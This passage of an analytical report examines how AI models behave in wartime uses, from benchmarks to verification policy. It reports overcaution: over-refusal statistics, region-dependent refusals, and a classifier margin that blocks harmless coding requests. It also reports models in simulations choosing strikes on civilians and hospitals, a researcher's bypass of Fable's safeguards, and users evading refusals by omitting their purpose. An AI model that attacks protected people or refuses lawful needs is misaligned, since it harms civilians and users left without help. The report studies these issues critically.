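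Gemini 2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Drinkall also gave each civilian or mixed-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks. As the fighting went on, the average expected toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These percentages sound worse than the behaviour behind them. Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and an average of 3.5 of Llama 3.1's choices were attacks on civilian targets. The designers had also listed a hospital as a possible target, which no lawful military staff would do. Drinkall presents the work as a way of testing models and doesn't predict how a military version would behave. All three models are now old. Still, GPT-4o bombed civilian targets in a third of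 its simulated wars, even though it refused nearly every openly unlawful request from Mavi and colleagues. A provider that tested only for refusals would have missed those attacks.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026. It used 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed, and asked each model for a course of action. The table shows the share of legal constraints that the models' recommendations respected and how often the models refused to take part.

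| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The three models that complied most with the law also refused most, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model's refusals have nothing to do with how lawfully it behaves. But GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and still broke more rules. Most violations happened because a model failed to recognise that a legal rule applied. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent.

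The refusals also depended on the region. The three closed models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. Li and colleagues attribute this to filters on politically sensitive topics. Since the researchers had removed the names, the models must have recognised the conflicts or reacted to something else in the descriptions. If ordinary chatbots behave the same way, they may refuse questions from an aid worker in Gaza that they would answer for one in Kharkiv.

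The last three models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop, which is how a unit or field office without a connection would use them. They often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing them to save memory made this much worse, and Llama 3.2-3B in its most compressed form met only 7.5 per cent of the constraints.

The scoring has weaknesses. Three of the language models being tested also did the scoring, using checklists written by experts in military law. A checklist is a crude way to assess proportionality. The large gap between big and small models is more trustworthy than the difference of a few points between Claude and GPT.

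In November 2026 the American testing company Vals examined how models handle drone and satellite images. According to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek often marked civilians and surrendering soldiers as targets and seldom refused. Both this and EdgeRunner's apparently opposite finding can be true, because models seem to refuse requests that contain alarming words but comply when the task is dangerous and the wording is not alarming. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo had also answered a question with nothing alarming in it.

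### Volunteers in Sudan

When aid volunteers ask a model for help, the danger of an unlawful answer is usually small, so the choice is mostly between no help and help that might be wrong. The best account of how volunteers deal with this comes from Sudan, where war broke out in April 2023. More than a third of the country's health facilities no longer function, and 33.7 million people need aid. Much of this aid comes from the Emergency Response Rooms, which began as WhatsApp groups and are now a network of over 26,000 volunteers who run kitchens, clinics and shelters.

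For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 of these volunteers and interviewed 15 in August and September 2026. Of the 89, 49 (55.1 per cent) said they used generative AI in their work, 30 said they did not, and ten were unsure. Those who used it mostly used ChatGPT or Gemini on their own phones. Their most common tasks were translating, analysing data and writing social media posts.

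Some interviewees described more urgent uses. One, a volunteer, imagined a girl having a seizure in a shelter during the fighting, with no doctor present and travelling to one likely to endanger her life. The volunteer said that in that position you have to turn to AI. The volunteer had also asked chatbots how to help people who were too frightened to eat, and what activities might calm children who could hear gunfire.

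Another volunteer was inspecting a dialysis centre's solar panels and needed to know whether shadows would fall on them. He had no measuring tape and did not expect to be able to return, so he gave Gemini his photographs and the position of the sun. He later took its assessment to the engineer, who already knew about the problem.

The difference between these two cases explains the study's main finding, that in war AI is most useful where its answers are hardest to check. The volunteer at the dialysis centre could wait for an engineer, but someone beside a girl with a seizure could not wait for a doctor, and would need the chatbot because there was no doctor to correct it. In peacetime a provider can tell users to consult a professional and expect many to do so, but that advice may be useless in Khartoum.

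Some facts are also missing from any source a model could search. Prices and exchange rates in Sudan can change so fast that a project's budget is wrong within a week. One volunteer who uses AI to organise her work would not ask it what a community needs, because "AI does not know the actual situation". Of the people surveyed, 41.6 per cent thought AI's information was usually accurate, and 70.8 per cent said they usually had to verify it. But almost 30 per cent disagreed that inaccurate information could harm the people they help.

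The study's researchers found volunteers through existing contacts, and most participants needed a phone, a connection and some safety to take part, so the people in the worst conditions are probably missing. For security reasons, all but one interviewee declined to share their screen. The medical example was hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the chatbots' advice was good. The study therefore provides strong evidence of why volunteers turn to AI but little evidence of how well it serves them.

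### Phones and lists of names

Carrying a phone can put someone in danger before they ask a chatbot anything, and better answers from the model would not remove that danger. A volunteer who had worked on the front line said that at one time "having a phone was itself a crime". Armed men could search a phone and treat messages or search histories as proof of support for the other side, and the owner risked detention or death. The volunteer used to leave his phone at the hospital or hide it, and did not have it with him when he was arrested.

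Other volunteers worried about the people on their lists. One coordinates services for women and stores beneficiaries' details online, but she would never give an AI tool a handwritten list to type up. Another lets AI draft project descriptions and adds the names and budgets himself. Three people who said they followed similar rules also described work in which they seemed to upload names, numbers or original records. The researchers could not tell whether these three had removed identifying details first.

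Some aid groups are not allowed to send sensitive data to an outside company. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) therefore included open-weight models among the 46 it compared. Ali and colleagues cite its finding that a model with a good average score could still be weak at picking out concerns about physical safety and discrimination. An aid group sorting hundreds of interviews would especially want to find those concerns.

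Keeping data private may also reduce accuracy, because the small models that a field office can afford to run did by far the worst in the tests by Li and colleagues. Those tests were about military plans, so they do not show that a small model would be equally bad at typing up a list or translating a leaflet, but they are a reason to test the model on the actual task before relying on it.

### Civilians and their languages

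There is much less evidence about civilians who ask a chatbot whether a strike is coming or where to shelter. The Sudanese volunteers are civilians in the same war, but Ali and colleagues labelled only one of the 217 interview passages they selected for analysis as seeking AI's help to interpret a threat from the conflict. The interviews were about the volunteers' work, so this doesn't show that such questions are rare. The companies that run ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could count these questions and publish rough totals by country without endangering anyone.

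Questions about first aid, shelter and road safety need different treatment. First aid changes slowly, and a model can have learned it well from medical texts. Advice on sheltering in a building, such as staying away from windows and putting walls between yourself and the street, is also fairly stable. But a model with no live source cannot know whether a particular road is under fire tonight, and even one that searches the web may find a report from yesterday. A frightened person may not notice that a reply has moved from general advice to a guess about the road outside.

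People who speak widely used languages tend to get better answers. Ali and colleagues cite research by others showing that models often do poorly in some of the less common languages spoken in crises. In that research, a model also rated the urgency of identical emergencies very differently depending on the language used to describe them. If an aid group used such a model to decide which messages to answer first, people could wait longer for help because of the language they wrote in.

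Even Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, causes problems for AI. Of the Sudanese survey respondents, 49.4 per cent said that AI's output was worse in Arabic or local dialects than in English, and fewer than half thought that it understood Sudanese words, places and context. One volunteer pointed out that many people near the border with Chad do not understand Arabic at all, so an Arabic leaflet about a clinic would not help them even if providers improved their models' Arabic.

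### What providers should do about it

A provider should measure how often its model refuses lawful requests and how often it answers unlawful ones, and publish the results together. The lawful questions should be ones that soldiers, aid workers and civilians ask, not ones chosen because models refuse them. The unlawful requests should include some in ordinary language. The provider also has to check whether the answers are right. An army that asks for "minimal refusal rates" could then get a model that rarely refuses lawful questions but still refuses unlawful requests. For models that help to plan operations, the provider should add simulations like Drinkall's, since refusals reveal so little about how a model chooses.

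In an emergency, the model should normally answer. A person who asks how to stop bleeding or position someone having a seizure has a lawful need, and the answer is of almost no use to anyone who means harm. The reply should begin with what to do now, then advise finding a doctor, with some indication of which signs justify the risk of the journey. This duty is stronger for hosted models, because their providers can correct a dangerous answer as soon as they learn of it.

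The case for refusing is strongest when a request describes a violation, or when an answer would give real help with one and the user offers no lawful purpose. The refusal should state the problem in one sentence. Mavi and colleagues found that a single standing instruction made most models explain their refusals much more often, so providers have little excuse for refusals that give no reason.

Providers owe accuracy to people in particular places, so an average score across the world's languages is not enough. A provider that knows it has many users in Sudan should test first aid, translation and safety advice in Sudanese Arabic, and tell users where the model does badly. If it cannot do this for every war, it can start where people are most likely to die from a mistake. The developer of an open-weight model should publish the same kind of results with the model files, including results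 for the compressed versions that people will actually run.

Warnings should specify what information the model lacks. Telling a volunteer to "check this information" is no use if they have nobody to check it with. It would help more to state that the model has no current information about the road, or that the price it gives is from March. Ali and colleagues ask providers to give a model's knowledge cutoff date and, when it searches, the source and date of what it found. The information may still be wrong, but these details let someone on the ground compare it with what they saw that morning.

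Ali and colleagues want providers to say plainly what data they store, for how long and why, and to let users limit it, with an option to have nothing stored where feasible. Providers have a reason to resist, because stored conversations help them find spies, propagandists and weapon makers. Some of this misuse can be caught without keeping requests for months, because a filter can check each one as it arrives. But an investigation that compares requests over several weeks needs records, so a provider that offers to delete everything immediately will catch less misuse. For lists of beneficiaries, that is probably acceptable, because a leak could get the people on them killed.

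Deleting records from a server does not delete them from a volunteer's phone, so providers should let people use a chatbot without leaving a history on the device, and quickly erase any history already there. Providers should also avoid telling aid groups that everyone needs the product. Some of the Sudanese volunteers had good reasons not to use AI, either because a colleague already did the work or because carrying the phone was too dangerous.

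## How much a model should know about who its user is

A deminer who asks how a particular fuse works may get a refusal, because a bomb-maker could send the same question. A provider would make this mistake less often if it had better evidence about who was asking. But collecting that evidence creates a record of who the user is, and in a war such a record can get the user killed.

Providers have six main sources of evidence about a user. The table lists them roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

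| Source | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the request | What the user wants done, if they describe it | Who is asking, and why |
| Unverified claim, such as "I am a medic" | What the user wants the model to believe | Whether it is true |
| Conversation history | Whether the claim fits weeks of earlier questions | Whether one person wrote them all, and whether that person's role has changed |
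| Account and location data | Roughly where the user is, who pays, and sometimes who owns the company | Which side the user is on, and whether the location is real |
| Identity documents | A name, a nationality and perhaps a profession | What the person will do with the answer |
| Government contract | Which organisation authorised the user | Which of its staff is typing, and whether the task is lawful |

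### What users write about themselves

A request seldom shows why the user is making it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, says that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

Users can tell the model who they are, but anyone can type "I am a medic" and the model cannot check it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the reply that would work best across that whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million means harm. It should answer others even if most senders have bad motives, because the answer can do little damage.

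What users say about themselves changes who is likely to be asking. People who say they are doctors when they ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller probably include a larger share of doctors than people who only ask about the dose. Claude may therefore give them more latitude, while bearing in mind that some are lying. Askell and colleagues also count excessive caution as a drawback. Their document covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic has specialised models that do not fully fit it, so a soldier on a classified network may get different treatment.

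OpenAI separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can change. Someone who claims to be a deminer may get a more detailed answer about mines, but the claim cannot override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 but left this order of authority basically unchanged.

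Anthropic has been just as firm about the worst requests. In 2025, its standing instructions to Claude (*System Prompts*) ruled out help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and with malicious code, even if the user seemed to have a good reason. Anthropic also forbids users to misrepresent their professional credentials. This rule puts more of the blame on a user who lies about being a medic, though it doesn't help Claude detect the lie.

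A user's long history with a model is harder to fake than a single claim about who they are. OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec added guidance on how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to judge what a user intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the model should not read too much into that history or reveal private details from it. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* argues that someone who has credibly worked as a nurse through many conversations may deserve trust, but someone who makes the claim in a first message does not. People learn which claims work and tell others, so a sound rule must still work once users know it.

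This is good advice only for users who have had time to build up a chat history. A real nurse who opens a new account during a bombardment has none, while a hostile intelligence service can spend a month faking one. A family may share one phone, so its history may mix several people. History also goes out of date, as it would have for Andrii Yukhno when he moved from aid work to attack drones.

### Regional and ownership limits

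Providers use account and location data mainly to decide which countries and companies to serve. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in Russia. Anthropic's list of supported places has included Ukraine except for Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, which US sanctions specifically target. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China, even if the companies themselves operate elsewhere.

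Limits based on a user's location are cheap to apply and need no documents from ordinary users. But they block a nurse in the Russian city of Rostov as well as a drone maker on the same street, and they also block Ukrainian civilians in occupied Donetsk. Users can evade them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from another country. Ownership rules are harder to evade because companies have registered owners and bank accounts, though a state can still set up a front company.

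A regional limit is a kind of sanction on a place. A provider may have good reasons to impose one, including a legal duty, but shouldn't treat the limit as evidence of what any particular user is doing.

### Documents and approved users

An identity document links an account to a name and a nationality, and a professional licence adds a job. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked for government-issued identification from developers who want some of its most advanced models. However, documents reveal little about conduct. For example, they do not show whether an accountant flies attack drones on Saturdays.

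Providers have gone furthest with verification in cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Anthropic has programmes for security researchers and life scientists, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, on 30 October 2026. OpenAI must approve both the customer's organisation and each user, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Approval for a related product, Rosalind Discovery, does not carry over. The model also stays off in a company's account until an administrator enables it.

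Professionals need these programmes partly because providers deliberately block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find that frustrating. Approved users can get help with some of the requests that would otherwise be blocked.

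A government that signs a contract vouches for everyone on a network at once. For users, this is the most intrusive source of information about who they are, because a defence ministry will usually have checked its staff's backgrounds, but the provider may still learn very little. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform, the provider knows from the contract only that the person asking is one of 3 million users, who could be a pay clerk or a targeting officer.

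### The order to suspend Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the US government made access to two Claude models depend on the user's nationality. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered its own foreign employees.

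The directive therefore distinguished users only by citizenship. It made no distinction between soldiers and surgeons, or between citizens of allied and enemy countries. An American criminal could have kept access while a network engineer at a Ukrainian hospital lost it. In practice both lost access, because Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and switched the models off for everyone.

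The government was concerned about something the model could do. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, foreigners could get almost everything the order denied them elsewhere.

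The government did not publish the order. Its legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but never one that covered every foreigner.

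Checking users' nationality would also have required more than asking for a passport at login. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that foreign staff may reach a restricted model through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent. Each business that had built Claude into its software might have had to sort its own employees by nationality.

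Officials made one exception while the order was in force, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", Fortune (2026) reported. That is a precedent for a government deciding which defenders may use a restricted model, although these defenders protect computer networks rather than territory.

The dispute ended with the government lifting the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that checks requests and blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Users around the world got Fable back the next day without having to prove their nationality. But the classifier also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable even harder to use for defending networks.

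### Deminers, medics and volunteers

A programme like the ones for biologists could work well for deminers, who need details about fuses and explosives that a provider has good reason to keep from strangers. International standards provide for national authorities to accredit demining organisations, so a provider could approve an accredited organisation and let it choose which staff to enrol. The provider could loosen its safeguards on questions about recognising and disposing of munitions and still refuse to help build them. The farmer who surveys his own field would not qualify, but he mainly needs to recognise a mine and keep away from it, and a model can explain that to anyone.

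Medics need such a programme less, because almost nothing they ask about would be dangerous for others to know. If a provider gave its best advice on bleeding only to licensed users, it would exclude most of the volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms and anyone alone with a wounded relative. Verification would help with a few subjects, such as how a nerve agent affects the body, where a filter against chemical weapons may block a doctor's question. In those cases, a hospital could vouch for its staff.

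Before applying a rule for volunteers who arm a defending army, someone would have to decide which army is defending. Ukraine's defence ministry could confirm in a letter that Yukhno's workshop supplies its brigades, Russia's could do the same for a workshop in Rostov, and both letters could be genuine. International humanitarian law gives a provider no basis for preferring either letter, because it applies equally to both sides.

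A separate body of law, on when states may use force at all, does distinguish between the sides in a war. It permits self-defence and forbids aggression, and in March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Most wars get no such clear verdict. In Sudan, the army is fighting a paramilitary force it shared power with until 2023, and each blames the other for starting the war.

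People who want elected governments to set the limits would particularly resent a provider that picked a side itself. The UN Security Council could in principle decide, but Russia has a veto. That leaves the provider's home government, which already chooses between foreign armies when it imposes sanctions and licenses arms exports. It has the legal authority, and its voters can remove it. But it can also change its policy suddenly, as Ukraine found when it briefly lost access to American satellite images.

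For weapons work, the home government is still the least bad choice. If Ukraine wants its volunteer makers to have a model's help with attack drones, it could bring them under its own contract and vouch for them, and Washington could license or block the arrangement. The provider could still decline. Volunteers outside such an arrangement would have to follow the public rules. A register of approved workshops would also be a list of buildings that Russia could probably attack lawfully, so joining it might make a volunteer less safe.

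### A detector for combatants

Instead of asking users for identity papers, a provider could try to guess which of them are combatants from what they write, when they write it and roughly where they are. Suppose it has a million users in a war zone, 2 per cent of whom are combatants, and builds a detector that correctly identifies 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and a real detector might well do worse.

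| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Everyone else | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 67,000 people, of whom 18,000, or about 27 per cent, are combatants. A flagged user is therefore about 13 times as likely to be a combatant as a user picked at random. Nearly three in four flags are still wrong, because non-combatants outnumber combatants 49 to 1, and so a small error rate among non-combatants produces more flags than a high success rate among combatants.

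The result also depends on where the detector is used. In a town near the front where 20 per cent of users are combatants, about 82 per cent of its flags would be correct. In a distant city where 0.2 per cent are combatants, fewer than 4 per cent would be correct. The provider would need to know these shares to interpret a flag, but armies try to keep troop locations secret.

The 5 per cent error rate is an average, and some groups would be wrongly flagged more often than others. A detector that looks for words such as "shrapnel", "drone" and "casualty" will flag medics, deminers and war reporters. Suppose 20,000 of the million users do such work and the detector wrongly flags half of them. The overall error rate could still be 5 per cent, but 10,000 of the 49,000 users wrongly flagged would be among the people a provider most wants to help.

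Mistakes also build up. If the detector ran separately on each conversation and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64 per cent of non-combatants at least once in 20 conversations. Real errors would tend to affect the same people repeatedly, which would lower that figure but leave those people worse off.

If the provider closed every flagged account, 49,000 non-combatants would lose access to the model and 2,000 combatants would keep it. Closing the accounts of the 18,000 combatants who were correctly flagged would not always be a gain either, because many of their questions are ones a provider should want to answer, such as how to stop bleeding or what they owe a prisoner. Being a combatant is not a violation, so even a perfect detector of combatants would be a poor tool for stopping violations.

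A mistaken warning does much less harm. If each flagged user saw two sentences of advice, 49,000 people would lose a few seconds, so the provider could flag more people in order to miss fewer. But the warning about direct participation in hostilities is of no use to a soldier, whom the enemy may lawfully attack anyway, and the provider can identify the civilians who need it by the acts they describe.

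A detector of combatants would be better suited to triggering general advice, such as a reminder that anyone who searches the phone may be able to read the conversation. The reminder should never reveal that the detector flagged the user as a combatant. A message that began "You appear to be a combatant" could get the user killed at a checkpoint, and it would be wrong almost three times out of four.

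### What a record can do to the people in it

The detector's output is also a list of 67,000 suspected fighters. Russia and Ukraine would each want such a list of the other's fighters. If the enemy obtained it, it would expose 18,000 real combatants and wrongly mark 49,000 other people as combatants. An army looking for targets might attack people on the list without checking whether they were combatants.

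Organizations have lost control of records like this before. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured American devices holding fingerprints and iris scans that US forces had collected from Afghans, including some who had worked with those forces. In late 2021, hackers broke into the ICRC's systems and gained access to data on more than 515,000 people, many of whom were missing or had lost contact with their families. In 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

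A court order, like a break-in, can expose user records. In May 2025, an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. A government that wanted to identify deserters, or people who had helped the other side, could seek an order under its own law against a provider with staff or servers in its territory.

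Identity checks also exclude people who have no papers. Families who flee at night leave documents behind, and the office that could replace them may be destroyed or under enemy control. A nationality check could also classify a Ukrainian civilian as Russian, because Russia has pressed people in occupied parts of Ukraine to take Russian passports. A provider that required documents for advice on shelter or first aid would often turn away the people in most danger.

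A provider that knows nothing about its users has to apply the same rule to everyone. Any filter strict enough to stop a bomb-maker will also stop a deminer. Anthropic accepted this kind of tradeoff when it gave Fable a wide safety margin, knowingly refusing honest programmers in order to stop a few attackers. A provider that verified some of its users could give them fuller answers without giving the same answers to strangers.

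A provider that judges requests instead of people still needs records. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to defeat the safeguards. A month of someone's questions may make it obvious that they are a fighter, even though the records don't label them as one.

A provider can limit the danger by keeping less information about its users. An approved demining organisation could issue its own access codes, so that the provider would hold only the organisation's name and a note that an account is valid. The organisation already has a staff list to protect, so this would not create a new one. The provider could also delete its copies of documents after checking them and store only the result. Above all, it should not give users permanent labels such as "combatant" based on guesswork, because those labels could be leaked or stolen.

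### Judging the act

A provider can judge what a user wants to do without knowing who the user is. Anthropic says its usage policy focuses on how people use its products and does not categorically exclude any industry. Outside government contracts, its ban on putting weapons on drones applies equally to a general and a teenager. A provider can enforce a rule about acts without checking passports or creating a list of fighters. The rule also still works when a food volunteer starts building drones, because the provider judges the current request.

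One objection is that such a rule rewards users for withholding their purpose. A volunteer maker who mentions explosives gets a refusal, while one who writes "one kilogram payload" gets an answer, so users will soon learn what to leave out. That is tolerable when the answer adds little to what is already on hobbyists' forums. It is much less tolerable for detailed help with a warhead, but the technical question usually reveals the purpose in that case.

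Another objection is that the law sometimes depends on the person, since a civilian may be prosecuted for an attack that a soldier has a right to make. But a provider needs to know whether the act would harm people whom the law protects, and it can judge that without settling the user's legal position. A strike on a hospital, for example, is a crime whoever carries it out.

The strongest reason to look at the person as well is that some help is valuable to a profession but dangerous to everyone else. In those cases a provider should give verified professionals more access, and avoid taking away anyone's ordinary access based on a guess about who they are. A deminer who fails verification would then have the same access as any other member of the public. Sanctions and other laws will sometimes force a provider to exclude people, but it need not exclude more based on a detector that is usually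 wrong.

On this approach, all four people with the wobbling drone get the same answer. To answer, the model needs to know how heavy the load is, how far below the frame it hangs and whether it swings. It does not need to know whether the load is a camera, a box of antibiotics or a bomb, and it shouldn't ask. If the soldier or the volunteer maker mentions a bomb anyway, Anthropic's and OpenAI's public rules call for a refusal, and the model can explain in a sentence that it does not help with weapons. The soldier's army may be able to get that help under a contract.

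A follow-up question about how to release the load in flight is harder, because much the same mechanism can drop medicine to a cut-off village or a grenade into a trench. The wording may not show which use is intended, and an answer would help an attacker more than advice on tuning would. A cautious provider could explain how to lower a package on a line, which suits medicine much better than grenades, and reserve detailed help with free drops for aid groups it has approved. The aid volunteer would then have a reason to ask his organisation to vouch for him, and the farmer, whose camera stays on the drone, would never have to prove his identity.
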